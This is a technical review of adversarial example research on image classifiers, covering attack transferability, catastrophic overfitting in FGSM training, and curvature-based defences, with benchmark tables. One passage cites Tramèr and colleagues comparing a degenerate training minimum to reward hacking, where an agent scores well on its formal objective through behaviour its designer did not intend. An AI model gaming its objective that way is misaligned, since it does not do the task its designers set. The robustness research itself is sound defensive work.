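Plain FGSM still beats the plain iterated attack in a recent benchmark, but newer iterated attacks beat both by a wide margin. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style images at ε = 16/255 and tested them on seven other networks and five defences. The last column averages the error rates over these twelve targets.

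| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Mean of 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Plain iterated | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| DIM (momentum, random resizing) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.6% |
| PGN (flatness) | 98.7% | 88.7% | 50.1% | 68.2% |
| MEF (flatness) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 75.7% |
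| OPS (many transformations) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

FGSM beat the plain iterated attack on all twelve targets, though by less than a point on two of the defences. The iterated attack took ten steps of 1.6/255, the same short schedule that Zhang and colleagues had found to limit the attack, so the benchmark doesn't show that FGSM would beat a longer run. The FGSM perturbations also caused more errors on VGG-16 than on the source network, which supplied the gradients. Success on the source network is a poor guide to success on other models, although VGG-16 may simply make more errors to begin with.

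The momentum attack beat FGSM on eleven of the twelve targets. FGSM's perturbations already have the greatest possible length, so the newer attacks must be finding better directions. They do this by giving less weight to details of the source model's loss surface.

Input-transformation attacks compute gradients on altered versions of the image. DIM resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size, while OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes such transformations as a way to simulate different models, so that the attack doesn't overfit to one.

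Flatness attacks search for a perturbation such that the source's loss stays high in every direction around it. If the target's loss surface resembles a slightly shifted copy of the source's, a perturbation on a broad plateau still works after the shift, while one on a narrow peak may not. PGN penalises the size of the gradient at the perturbed image, and MEF raises the lowest loss it finds nearby. A small gradient does not guarantee a plateau, because the gradient is also zero at the top of a smooth, narrow peak. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) treats misleading flatness as an unsolved problem and proposes an attack that optimises two orders of flatness together.

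### How smoothness limits transfer

Demontis and colleagues call ε‖g_T‖₂ an upper bound on the loss increase from a transferred ℓ2 attack, but this is true only where the linear approximation of the target's loss holds. Their analysis has no Hessian term. They measure how much the source's loss at the attack point varies when they retrain the source on a fresh sample of data. If it varies a lot, the attack has probably found a peak specific to one training run. They conclude that simpler, more strongly regularised models usually make better sources, because their losses vary less.

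*TRS* (2021) includes the second-order term explicitly. It assumes that both models' gradients are β-Lipschitz and no longer than B. Let ρ be the cosine between the two gradients. The proof of its upper bound relies on the fact that no single direction can be close to two gradients that point in different directions. The best compromise lies halfway between them and has a cosine of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each. For any perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, at least one of the two models therefore has a gain of at most

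εB√((1 + ρ)/2) + βε²/2

The last term is the same limit on the linear approximation's error that bounds FGSM's shortfall. With B = 1, ε = 0.5 and perpendicular gradients, at least one model's loss rises by no more than 0.40 when β = 0.4. When β = 4, the limit is 0.85, more than the 0.5 possible on two linear losses with identical gradients. If the losses curve this strongly, perpendicular gradients at the image offer little protection against transfer.

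For targeted attacks, which push towards a chosen wrong class, the paper turns this reasoning into a limit on the probability that one perturbation fools both models:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + ρ)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, ℓ_min is either model's smallest loss for the chosen class on any image, and ρ is now the largest cosine on any image. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive. A companion theorem gives a lower bound that rises with the smallest cosine. Increasing β raises the upper bound and lowers the lower one, so the gradients at the original images become less informative about transfer.

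These bounds are more useful for explaining the trend than for calculating transfer rates. A ReLU network generally has no finite β, because its gradient jumps at the kinks. If any image already looks like the chosen class, ℓ_min is close to zero, which makes the denominator negative.

An experiment with ensembles of CIFAR-10 networks supports the claim that smoothness matters. The researchers trained one ensemble to have dissimilar gradients and another to have smooth losses as well, then attacked each with full access to its gradients. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, the first kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under 50 steps of PGD, while the second kept 44.2% under FGSM and 15.1% under PGD. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have judged the first ensemble more robust.

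### Beating another attack without beating the maximum

Even when FGSM transfers better than an iterated attack, its gain is no higher than the target's attainable gain, and often far below it. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, FGSM perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images, whereas the plain iterated attack computed on Inception v4 itself fooled it on 99.9%.

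Occasionally a transferred perturbation does more damage than an attack that uses the target's own gradients. This happens when those gradients are a poor guide to which perturbations raise the target's loss. Tramèr and colleagues used transferred perturbations to expose this kind of gradient masking.

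## How training on single-step attacks bends the loss

Training on single-step attacks caused the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues exposed. Instead of becoming robust as intended, a network can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface until a single step no longer produces damaging perturbations.

### Two ways to lower the loss on FGSM examples

With s = sign(g), the loss on an FGSM example is, to second order,

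L(x + εs) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs

Describing FGSM training as a gradient penalty uses only the first two terms of the loss's Taylor expansion. The third term is negative wherever the loss bends downwards along the FGSM direction, so training can lower the FGSM loss by bending it further downwards as well as by shrinking the gradient. The loss may therefore turn down before the end of the FGSM step instead of becoming flat around each image, and only flatness protects against other attacks.

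Tramèr and colleagues describe two global minima of single-step training, both of which exist if the network is flexible enough. At the robust minimum, no permitted perturbation causes a high loss. At the other, which they call degenerate, the loss on FGSM examples is far below the highest loss a permitted perturbation can cause. They compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer didn't intend.

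A one-pixel image with a budget of 1 shows what a degenerate solution can look like:

| Change to the pixel | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The loss slopes upwards at the original image, so FGSM raises the pixel by 1 and reaches a loss of 0.01. Training on that point has almost no effect because the loss is already so low, although lowering the pixel by 1 would give a loss of 5. PGD also fails if it starts at the original image, because it stops at the small peak near 0.1. If it starts at −0.5, it follows the slope to −1 and reaches the loss of 5.

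### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in two ImageNet networks, an Inception v3 trained by Kurakin and colleagues and an Inception-ResNet v2. Both were trained on a single-step attack, a version of FGSM that steps towards the class the network ranks last, with a budget of up to 16/256.

On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after this single step with the loss after an iterated attack. The single step reached 19% of the iterated attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. For Inception-ResNet v2, the figures were 17% and 8%. The paper says "within 19%" of the optimum, but it later calls the figure a ratio and treats a higher value as better, so the figures are read here as shares of the iterated attack's loss. The single step was thus a poor substitute for the iterated attack even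 before adversarial training, and a worse one afterward.

The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the gradients had become less informative. A gradient penalty should shorten the gradient, but its average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the trained network's loss was not flatter around its images.

To avoid the misleading gradient at the original image, R+FGSM first moves every pixel value up or down by α at random, then computes the gradient at the new point and takes a sign step of size ε − α. With α = ε/2, each pixel ends either at its original value or ε away from it. On a linear loss, the attack with this α would gain only half as much as FGSM on average, because the effects of the random step average to zero. The table shows how often each attack caused errors at ε = 16/256. All the gradient steps aim at the class the model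 rates least likely.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Single step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
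| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

Under the single-step attack alone, the adversarially trained networks seem to lose almost no accuracy. But perturbations computed from Inception v4 cause them to make more errors than perturbations computed from their own gradients, and adding a random step before the gradient step raises the error rate of the trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. For that network, a random first step even works better than a first step along the gradient at the image.

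The random step also strengthened the attack on the ordinary networks, which suggests that the loss is often rougher at an image than a short distance away. But training with this step still left a small MNIST network vulnerable to multi-step attacks. After training on R+FGSM examples, the network kept over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights. The network in training can't weaken those perturbations by bending its own loss. Over a set of transferred attacks, this lowered Inception-ResNet v2's worst error rate from 34.5% to 27.0%. It didn't make the networks robust to iterated attacks that used their own gradients.

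### Label leaking

Label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues named in 2016, is another reason a network trained on FGSM examples can classify them better than unaltered images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. In logistic regression, the perturbation is always −εy sign(w), so there are only two possible patterns, one for each class. If a deep network's perturbations were even roughly as regular, the network could learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it.

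An attack that steps towards the class the network ranks last avoids this direct leak because it doesn't use the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues trained their networks on such an attack, so label leaking is unlikely to explain their results. Their transfer experiments also point to a different cause, which is that the adversarially trained network produces less damaging perturbations. Perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on Inception v4, while those from the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused only 31.1%. Inception v4 had never trained on either kind, so it couldn't have learned to read the label from them.

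### Catastrophic overfitting

Smaller networks can change to a degenerate solution within one epoch. Their accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero, while their accuracy under the single-step training attack stays high or rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and Teymourian and colleagues credit Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020) with identifying it.

Teymourian and colleagues reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with an 18-layer PreActResNet, a residual network that applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution. After FGSM training, its accuracy was 83.8% on unaltered images, 69.7% under FGSM and 0.01% under ten-step PGD. The same network trained on ten-step PGD had 54.4% accuracy under FGSM and 50.6% under PGD. FGSM accuracy far above the usual level is therefore a reason to suspect a collapse.

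The FGSM score of a collapsed network depends strangely on the length of the step. The same researchers tested a network that had trained on FGSM at 8/255 with several other budgets:

| Test budget | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |

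Lengthening the step from 3/255 to 5/255 raises accuracy by 53 points, so even an attacker restricted to the FGSM direction could do much more damage with a shorter step. Plots of a collapsed network's loss around an image show a bump close to the image and a flat stretch beyond it.

Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. A fixed attack always samples the loss at the same distance from the input, so the network can lower the loss there and leave the bump between the input and that point. A larger training budget moved the accuracy peak further out and a smaller one made it sharper, which supports this explanation.

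### Random starts and longer perturbations

The best-known remedy adds noise before the gradient step. In Wong and colleagues' version, which Teymourian and colleagues retrained for comparison, the attack first moves each pixel value by a uniformly random amount between −ε and ε, where ε = 8/255. It then computes the gradient, moves each value by 10/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the total change to the same range.

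According to Teymourian and colleagues, Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that this works because adding noise and then clipping shortens the perturbations. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in *Make Some Noise* (2022), doubling the noise to 2ε, taking a sign step of ε and dropping the clipping.

Simple averages show how much these attacks differ. The first three columns below assume a linear loss and ignore pixel range limits. The last two give Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results under ten-step PGD.

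| Training attack | Average predicted gain, relative to FGSM | Root-mean-square change | Largest change | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | ε | ε | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Random start, with clipping | 0.86 | 0.89ε | ε | 47.16% | 0.06% |
| Stronger noise, no clipping | 1 | 1.53ε | 3ε | 48.73% | 49.48% |

Shorter perturbations may help explain why a random start worked for the smaller network, but they can't explain the success of the stronger noise, which makes perturbations about 53% longer than FGSM's. Teymourian and colleagues attribute that success to the variety of the perturbations. If they end at many distances and in many directions, the training objective can't be met by lowering the loss at only one distance.

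A random start alone is unreliable. On an 18-layer ResNet, it gave an average PGD accuracy of 15.95% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 21.98, which is consistent with one run staying robust and two collapsing.

### Remedies that check the loss surface

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, penalises changes in the gradient's direction by adding λ(1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))) to the training loss, where η is uniform noise within the budget. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests, it kept the PreActResNet robust on CIFAR-10, with 47.02% accuracy under PGD. But on PathMNIST, a dataset of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, accuracy under PGD was 0.78%. Increasing λ from 0.2 to as much as 1 never raised this accuracy above 8.65%.

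One possible reason is that GradAlign compares gradients at random neighbours, while single-step training fails along the attack direction. Melamed and colleagues also found larger gradient changes in that direction. Teymourian and colleagues argue that GradAlign restricts the network in directions that don't matter to an attacker, which may reduce accuracy.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), Kim, Lee and Lee observed that the loss becomes distorted along the single-step perturbation. Their method therefore tries several fractions of the full step and trains on the one that gives the lowest accuracy. Between the 3/255 and 5/255 steps in the table of test budgets, it would pick 3/255. Each fraction requires another forward pass.

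*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) focuses on abnormal adversarial examples, which arise in training when the attack's gradient step lowers the loss instead of raising it. On a quadratic loss, this happens when the step is more than twice as long as the one that maximizes the loss. In a ReLU network, the step must also have crossed at least one kink.

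Lin describes a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary further, and the distortion produces more of them. This makes sense if the step has passed over a peak, because training then lowers the loss beyond the peak, where it is already low, but not at the peak itself. Lin's method penalises these examples according to how common they are in a batch, how far their loss falls and how much their logits change. He found that suppressing them can prevent catastrophic overfitting.

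Abnormal examples probably don't start catastrophic overfitting, though. In a run that Teymourian and colleagues followed closely, they became more common only after the accuracies under FGSM and PGD had begun to separate. Lin's penalty also failed on PathMNIST with its recommended settings, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.89%.

ZeroGrad, another method in the comparison, leaves pixels with small slopes unchanged, since their signs are the most likely to flip during the step. It reached 47.84% PGD accuracy on the PreActResNet but only 0.01% on the wide network, so removing the least reliable signs doesn't always prevent collapse.

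### PertAlign, a cosine that comes free with training

Single-step training already computes two gradients per batch, one at the start of the attack step and one at its end to update the weights. Teymourian and colleagues extend the second backward pass to the pixels, which takes almost no extra computation, and call the cosine between the two input gradients PertAlign.

Its connection with the Hessian follows from a short calculation:

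1. After a short step of length α along s, the gradient is g′ ≈ g + αHs.
2. Split Hs into a part along g and a perpendicular part of length q. The part along g changes only the gradient's length, to first order.
3. The perpendicular part turns the gradient by an angle of about αq/‖g‖₂.
4. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so 1 − PertAlign ≈ α²q²/(2‖g‖₂²).

PertAlign is therefore sensitive to curvature that changes the gradient's direction but hardly affected by curvature that changes only its length. How far to move along s depends instead on r = sᵀg′/‖g‖₁, the ratio of the slope along s at the end of the step to the slope at the start. The two-pixel surfaces from the discussion of the quadratic approximation show the difference. They all have g = (1, 0.5), and the trial step moves each pixel by 0.1.

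| Surface | Gradient after the trial step | PertAlign | Remaining slope r | Best step length along s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low forecast | (1.4, 0.9) | 0.99 | 1.53 | Full budget |
| Overshoot | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.1875 |
| Wrong corner | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.1875 |

PertAlign differs greatly between the overshoot and wrong-corner surfaces, although the best step length is the same on both. It is nearly as high on the wrong-corner surface as on the low-forecast surface, even though a full FGSM step lowers the loss on the former and FGSM is optimal on the latter. A high PertAlign after a short trial step therefore doesn't guarantee that the full step raises the loss.

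The cosine worked better as a warning during training. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3825. Teymourian and colleagues describe PertAlign as the earliest indicator they compared, but in this run the GradAlign cosine and another measure of linearity began to move at the same time. PertAlign's clear advantage is that it needs no extra passes through the network.

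### How SORA chooses its step

SORA, the training method that Teymourian and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adjusts the step length with r instead of the cosine. It starts from the earlier formula for the best step length, α/(1 − r), which is a secant estimate based on the slopes at both ends of a trial step of length α. SORA turns this estimate into a training procedure:

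1. Add uniform noise of up to ε to each pixel value, and compute the gradient there.
2. Move each value in the direction of its gradient sign, by its own random length between 0 and α*.
3. Clip the result to the valid pixel range, but not to the budget ε.
4. Run one backward pass to update the weights and obtain g′.
5. For the next batch, set α* to α₀/(1 − r), where r is now a running average over batches. If the result exceeds 2ε, or if r is 1 or more, use 2ε.

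The constant α₀ is 0.02, or 5.1/255, and each new batch contributes 5% to the running average. Using an average from earlier batches avoids a separate trial step, but it assumes that the loss bends in roughly the same way for different images and changes slowly during training.

Replacing the actual trial length with a constant has a side effect. Suppose the loss along the step is a parabola that peaks at t*. The average step is α*/2, so 1 − r is α*/(2t*), and the rule returns 2α₀t*/α*. With the running average to damp its changes, it settles at

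α* = √(2α₀t*)

For a peak at 16/255, the largest step is then 12.8/255 and the average step is 6.4/255. For a peak at 4/255, they are 6.4/255 and 3.2/255. SORA therefore shortens its steps when the loss bends down early, but unlike the secant formula, it isn't designed to step to the peak. Teymourian and colleagues note that their derivation holds if the constant is small enough, but its value still affects the step size at which the rule settles.

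### What SORA achieves

On CIFAR-10, SORA hardly ever shortened its steps. Apart from a few early batches, α* stayed at the cap of 2ε, so the method acted as a fixed attack with random step lengths. Its perturbations then have an average predicted gain equal to FGSM's and a root-mean-square size of 1.29ε. The results on PreActResNet-18 are close to those of the stronger-noise method on CIFAR-10 and far better on PathMNIST:

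| Training method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, no attack | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.80% | 0.00% | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| Random start | 82.61% | 42.48% | 60.34% | 1.03% |
| Stronger noise | 79.05% | 43.95% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.78% | 42.30% | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.37% | 46.15% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

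On PathMNIST, SORA kept changing its step length, and that adjustment accounts for most of its advantage. Without it, PGD accuracy fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Giving all pixels the same step length lowered it only to 45.35%, so the extra variety between pixels contributed little there, despite its place in the theory of epsilon overfitting. (The random start still supplied some variety.)

Halving the stronger-noise method's step also raised its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. SORA worked on both datasets with the same settings, though the researchers had used PathMNIST to choose α₀. With α₀ = 0.05 instead of 0.02, SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST dropped to 19.90%.

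The results tables of Teymourian and colleagues contain exceptions to their claim that SORA matches or beats the best single-step methods in every setting they tested. NuAT, which penalises differences between the logits of unaltered and attacked images, reached 45.90% accuracy under AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 PreActResNet, though it was less accurate on unaltered images. On PathMNIST, two-step PGD beat SORA by more than five points, but it needs three forward and three backward passes per batch, compared with two of each for SORA.

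### What happens to the weights

All these remedies treat catastrophic overfitting as a problem with the attack or with the loss around an image. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the path of the weights instead. He trained an 18-layer ResNet with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches, together with their exponential moving average, which blends each new set of weights into the earlier ones. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. The table compares two successive sets of saved weights with the moving average over the same period:

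| Measurement | Before the collapse | 100 batches later | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD perturbation | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Testing with a weak iterated attack would have hidden the failure. Accuracy under three PGD steps of size 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse, but ten-step PGD still broke the network.

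Pan then tested the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. Along the lines that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69–77% of its PGD accuracy, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so nothing in the training objective pushed the weights back. According to Pan, gradient noise moves the weights along such directions, and averaging cancels much of the movement.

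This led to a safeguard that resets the weights to their moving average when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops too far. Pan added it to a single-step method that penalises differences between the logits of unaltered and attacked images. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, but none of the four runs with it did, and those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

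The safeguard doesn't work for plain FGSM training. Pan's argument requires the drift to have no consistent direction, and he acknowledges that FGSM training violates this condition, so the average eventually follows the weights. Random wandering therefore can't fully explain the collapse in plain FGSM training, where he measured the drift in most detail. Something must keep pushing the weights in the same direction. The second-order term in the FGSM training loss could do this, because downward curvature along the step lowers that term.

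The flat path between the two solutions doesn't rule this out. Pan found that the training loss hardly changed around the time of the collapse, but it may fall as the network moves further from the robust solution. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, collapsed networks finished with much higher accuracy under FGSM than robust ones. A wide network trained with random starts reached 92.10%, compared with 57.04% for the same network trained on ten-step PGD. These are test accuracies, so they are only indirect evidence about the training loss.

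### Is curvature the cause?

The loss of a collapsed network must be strongly nonlinear somewhere in the neighbourhood of the input. FGSM's shortfall is at most twice the largest error of the linear approximation, so if an iterated attack reaches a loss 5 higher than FGSM does, that error must be at least 2.5. Researchers disagree about what makes training produce this nonlinearity.

The order of events fits the idea that the loss bends before robustness collapses. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD accuracy collapsed only afterward. PertAlign also gave an early warning in Teymourian and colleagues' run. But a change in the weights could produce both the misaligned gradients and the later loss of robustness, so timing alone can't show whether the misalignment is a cause or an early symptom.

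Experiments that change the training are better evidence, though their results could also have more than one cause. GradAlign's success on CIFAR-10 suggests that keeping gradients aligned can prevent the collapse. SORA also avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10, but its steps stayed at their maximum length, so correcting for measured curvature wasn't necessary there. On PathMNIST, that correction made a difference of 28 points.

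The data and the architecture must be part of the answer. Pan found that the collapse didn't affect all images at once. About 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median one, and those with the smallest margins tended to become vulnerable first. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

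Architecture matters too. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with plain FGSM, and on CIFAR-10 it didn't collapse, with an accuracy of 25.41% under FGSM and 25.39% under ten-step PGD. On PathMNIST, the same design reached 82.40% under FGSM but only 8.15% under PGD.

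## Penalising curvature, and attacking with it

Adversarial training makes networks more robust and their loss less curved, but that doesn't show whether the lower curvature causes the robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in 2018 by lowering the curvature directly, without training on any attacked images. Attacks provide a second test, because if curvature is why single steps fail, an attacker who measures it should do better than one who doesn't.

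### The CURE penalty

Their method, CURE (short for curvature regularisation), starts from a penalty on the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which counts upward and downward curvature alike. Computing all the eigenvalues for every training image would take far too long, but there is a way around it:

1. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is the trace of H².
2. If the entries of z are independent standard normal variables, the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix. The average of ‖Hz‖² = zᵀH²z is therefore the trace of H².
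3. Two gradients give Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x))/h, so the penalty is approximately the average of ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²/h².

Averaging over many random directions would still require many gradients per image, and most of them would be wasted because only a few eigenvalues are large. CURE therefore uses a single direction, z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂, since the loss tends to curve strongly along the gradient. With a constant κ that sets the strength of the penalty, the training objective is

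L(x) + κ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Using the gradient itself instead of its signs gave almost identical results.

CURE's penalty measures curvature in only one direction, so it can miss high curvature in others. In the three-class example with opposed rivals, the penalty is almost zero because the curvature along the FGSM direction is 0.08, but the curvature is 5.2 along the perpendicular direction, where the damaging perturbations lie. This wasn't a serious problem in the researchers' experiments, because the average curvature over 100 random directions also fell during training.

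The penalty also can't distinguish harmful curvature from harmless curvature. ‖Hz‖ is 4 on both the low-forecast and wrong-corner two-pixel surfaces, although FGSM is optimal on the first and lowers the loss on the second.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty for 20 epochs. The table shows the networks' accuracy at 8/255, where "attacked" means after 20 steps of PGD.

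| Network and test | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The networks had never trained on an attacked image, so flattening the loss was enough to produce most of the robustness that adversarial training gives. This agrees with the earlier bound from the loss being non-negative: if the loss is small at the image and nearly linear throughout the budget, it can't rise far. The researchers suggest that higher-order effects or badly chosen settings account for the remaining gap. (The adversarially trained results come from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so differences in training may also play a part.)

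### Flat at the image, steep further out

If h is too small, CURE can miss a loss that is flat at the image but steepens further out. In the earlier logistic regression example, where FGSM lowers a confident score from 8 to −2, the slope of the loss along the step rises from 0.003 to 8.8. Comparing the gradients at the two ends would give a large penalty, but comparing the gradient at the start with the one a tenth of the way along would show a change in slope of only 0.006.

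CURE's final value of h was 1.5, measured as an ℓ2 length. The paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, which would make the step only 0.027 levels per value. A range of 0 to 1 would make it about 7/255 per value, close to the attack budget, and fits better with the researchers' stated aim of measuring changes in the gradient over larger distances.

Yao and colleagues concluded in 2018 that robustness doesn't directly correlate with the input Hessian, the exact second derivatives of the loss at the image. They trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with different batch sizes. On test images, the network trained with batches of 512 had a top Hessian eigenvalue of 100 and a gradient length of 10.4, compared with 235 and 23.6 for batches of 32. The batch-512 network had the flatter loss but was less robust, with 12.9% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.02, compared with 31.2% for the batch-32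 network. A very confident network has small derivatives even when the decision boundary is close, so this result doesn't conflict with CURE if CURE measures curvature over a longer distance.

Stronger attacks can expose false robustness of this kind. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their wide CURE network with 40 and 100 steps of PGD, which lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also tried SPSA, which needs no gradients from the network. If misleading gradients had protected the network from PGD, SPSA should have lowered accuracy further than PGD did, but accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%.

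CURE's original results are nevertheless hard to reproduce. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained their own version in 2020 and tuned all the methods they compared to have similar accuracy on unaltered images. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, CURE kept only 23.0% accuracy, compared with 6.5% for a penalty on the gradient alone and 51.5% for adversarial training. Penalising curvature thus seems to help more than penalising the gradient, but CURE did much worse here than in the original results.

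### Penalising the worst linear error

Qin and colleagues dealt with the blind spots by searching the whole neighbourhood for the point where the linear approximation is worst. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) starts from a random perturbation and takes a few gradient steps to increase the error. If δ̂ is the perturbation it finds, the training objective is

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|gᵀδ̂|

Here γ(ε, x) is the error at δ̂, and λ and μ weight the two penalties. The objective follows their bound on how far the loss can change, |gᵀδ| + γ, but doesn't penalise that bound exactly, because the slope term is evaluated only at δ̂ and another perturbation may have a larger predicted gain.

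In 2019 they compared LLR with other methods on wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The strong attack is again their 200-step attack towards each wrong class. "Softplus" marks networks they trained themselves with a smooth version of ReLU.

| Network | No attack | 20 signed steps | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published | 80.76% | 39.76% | 37.57% |
| Adversarial training, published | 87.25% | 48.89% | 44.54% |
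| CURE, softplus | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training, softplus | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| TRADES, softplus | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR, softplus | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

The published CURE network was seven points less robust than the published adversarially trained one, so calling them "comparable" overstated CURE's robustness. Retraining the CURE network with softplus activations and a better learning-rate schedule raised its robustness by almost eight points.

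Under the 20-step attack, the softplus network with adversarial training looks the most robust. Its accuracy falls eight points under the strong attack, while LLR's falls three. LLR's smaller drop would be expected if its loss is closer to linear, since simple attacks then miss less. But TRADES, which has no explicit linearity penalty, loses only two points, so a small drop doesn't show that a linearity penalty caused it.

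Training with a very short search is a better test of LLR. For this comparison, Qin and colleagues set μ to zero, so they penalised only the error of the linear approximation.

| Steps in training | Adversarial training, strong attack | Linearity penalty, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 1.60% |
| 2 | 0.00% | 44.50% |

Penalising nonlinearity made the network robust with two gradient steps, while training on the attacked images did not. The penalty pushes the network away from the kind of loss surface on which short searches fail. One step was too few for either method, presumably because a single step also fails to find the largest deviation from linearity.

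LLR saved the most time on ImageNet. A 152-layer residual network trained with two LLR steps at 4/255 kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, against 39.7% for one trained with 30 steps of PGD. Training with LLR took 7 hours, compared with 36 for PGD on the same hardware. Without the slope term, LLR's accuracy fell to 41.3%. These tests used 1,000 images and didn't try every wrong class in turn. At 16/255, LLR kept only 6.1% accuracy under attack, about the same as adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 13 points lower.

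Penalties that contain a gradient also have a computational cost, because the weight update must differentiate that gradient. Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative, ELLE, in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting* (2024). It picks two random points a and b within the budget, and a third point c = (1 − t)a + tb between them. The penalty is

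(L(c) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b))²

This penalty is zero for a linear loss and contains only loss values, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. To second order, the quantity inside the brackets is −½t(1 − t)(a − b)ᵀH(a − b), so ELLE measures the curvature along a random direction. This signal can be weak. For example, if a loss with 3,072 inputs curves in only one direction, with an eigenvalue of 4, the average curvature along a random direction is about 0.0013.

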